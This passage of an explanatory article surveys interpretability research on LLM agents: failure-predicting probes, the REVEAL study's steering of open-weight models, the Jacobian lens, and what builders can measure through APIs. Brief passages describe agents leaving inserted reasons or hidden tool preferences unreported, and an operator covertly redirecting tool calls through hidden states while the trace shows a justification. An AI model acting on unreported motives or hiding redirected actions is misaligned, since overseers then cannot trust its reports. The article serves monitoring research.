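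On ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, the probes were right 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the step and the layer. On ScienceWorld, a similar game of school experiments, they were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar task types and 50% to 100% on new ones. The ALFWorld figures are all multiples of five, which would fit a test set of just 20 cases per step, so small differences mean little.

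These probes could give early warning of trouble, but they don't identify its cause. In the lamp example, a probe might signal trouble after the agent entered the order date, without indicating that the date was wrong. The probes also don't measure which tool the agent prefers. Kaur and colleagues pushed the agent towards the "success" pattern at its third step, which raised accuracy by 1.1%. Running the agent several times and keeping the best attempt raised it by 2.8%.

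Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, worked from the traces of a closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They fed its recorded text to three open-weight models and measured the hidden states of those models as they processed it. Four measurements describe each cycle of feedback and response:

| Measurement | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Update magnitude | How far the hidden state moves between the end of one response and the moment before the next, an interval that includes the tool result |
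| Directional retention | How much of that movement remains at the start and at the end of the next response |
| Verbal accessibility | How highly the words of the next response rank in a reading taken just before it |
| Cross-cycle consistency | Whether two successive movements point in the same direction |

Each of these measurements describes how another model processes text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, not how GPT-5.6 Sol itself works. The three open-weight models agreed well on cross-cycle consistency, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 on a set of command-line tasks. But they could agree because they all read the same text, so their agreement isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same internal pattern.

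Du and colleagues wanted to improve the smaller models rather than explain the larger one. They compared similar moments in successful and failed runs, averaged the differences in hidden states and added the result before each response. With this adjustment, Qwen3.6-27B solved 35 of 89 command-line tasks instead of 30, Gemma-4-31B solved 23 instead of 18, and GPT-OSS-20B solved 9 instead of 3. They computed the adjustment from runs on the same set of tasks they used for the test, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

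### Which states a model can put into words

A hidden state could affect a model's tool call even if the model can't describe that state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) address this possibility in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a limited set of contents becomes available to many mental processes at once, including speech.

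Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Du and colleagues used for verbal accessibility. It estimates which words a hidden state would tend to make the model write, immediately or later. To build the lens for a layer, researchers take many texts and measure how small changes in that layer's hidden states affect the hidden states near the end of the network. Averaging these effects gives a matrix $J$, and the scores for all possible tokens are

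$$s = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(Jh),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the result and $W$ is the part of the model that turns a hidden state into token scores.

Each token therefore has a direction in the hidden state that raises its score. Gurnee and colleagues define a "J-space" as the set of states formed by combining a small number of these directions. If this space acts as a workspace, a model should report what lies inside it more easily than what lies outside. In the order example, "the customer gave an order number" might well lie inside, but a slight preference for the first tool in the list might not. Asking the agent for its reasons would then be unlikely to reveal that preference. This is an inference from the idea of a workspace, and testing it would require measuring those particular states.

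A state that a model can report may still go unreported, as often happened with the reasons that researchers inserted into models' reasoning.

The lens also predicts responses poorly. In the early layers of GPT-OSS-20B, Du and colleagues found that the words of the coming response ranked, on average, above 71% of the vocabulary. But only 0.0245% of them were among the 50 highest-ranked tokens, which is about what a random ranking would give with this model's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Across the three models, the highest average for any group of layers was 1.59%.

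### What a builder can measure through an API

Most builders can't make these measurements on their own agents. Probes and lenses read the model's hidden states, and interventions change them partway through the computation. The API for a closed model normally allows neither. Replaying the trace in an open-weight model, as Du and colleagues did, doesn't give access to the closed model's hidden states.

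If an API returns token probabilities for tool calls, a builder may be able to get a similar warning of a wrong call without hidden states. In Wu and colleagues' test, comparing the probabilities of the full tool names ranked errors about as well as the tool vectors did. But this method needs a score for every candidate name. Computing those scores took more than twice as long as processing the prompt, and many APIs don't provide them.

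The company that runs the model could make the measurements and add them to the trace. Comparing a request with the tool vectors took Wu and colleagues less than a tenth of a millisecond. The agent's builder would have to supply a few example requests for each tool, and the company would need to check the warning against that agent's real errors.

A builder who runs an open-weight model can do all of this directly, given enough engineering time. The results would apply only to that model, so switching an agent to an open-weight model just to study it would change the behaviour being studied.

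Wu and colleagues warn that an operator could also use access to hidden states to redirect an important tool call without leaving any sign in the model's response. The trace would accurately record the redirected call, and the reasoning above it might even include a justification for it, as it did for "Baby Shark". To detect this, a builder would need a record of what the operator's software did to the model, which none of the trace formats described here include.
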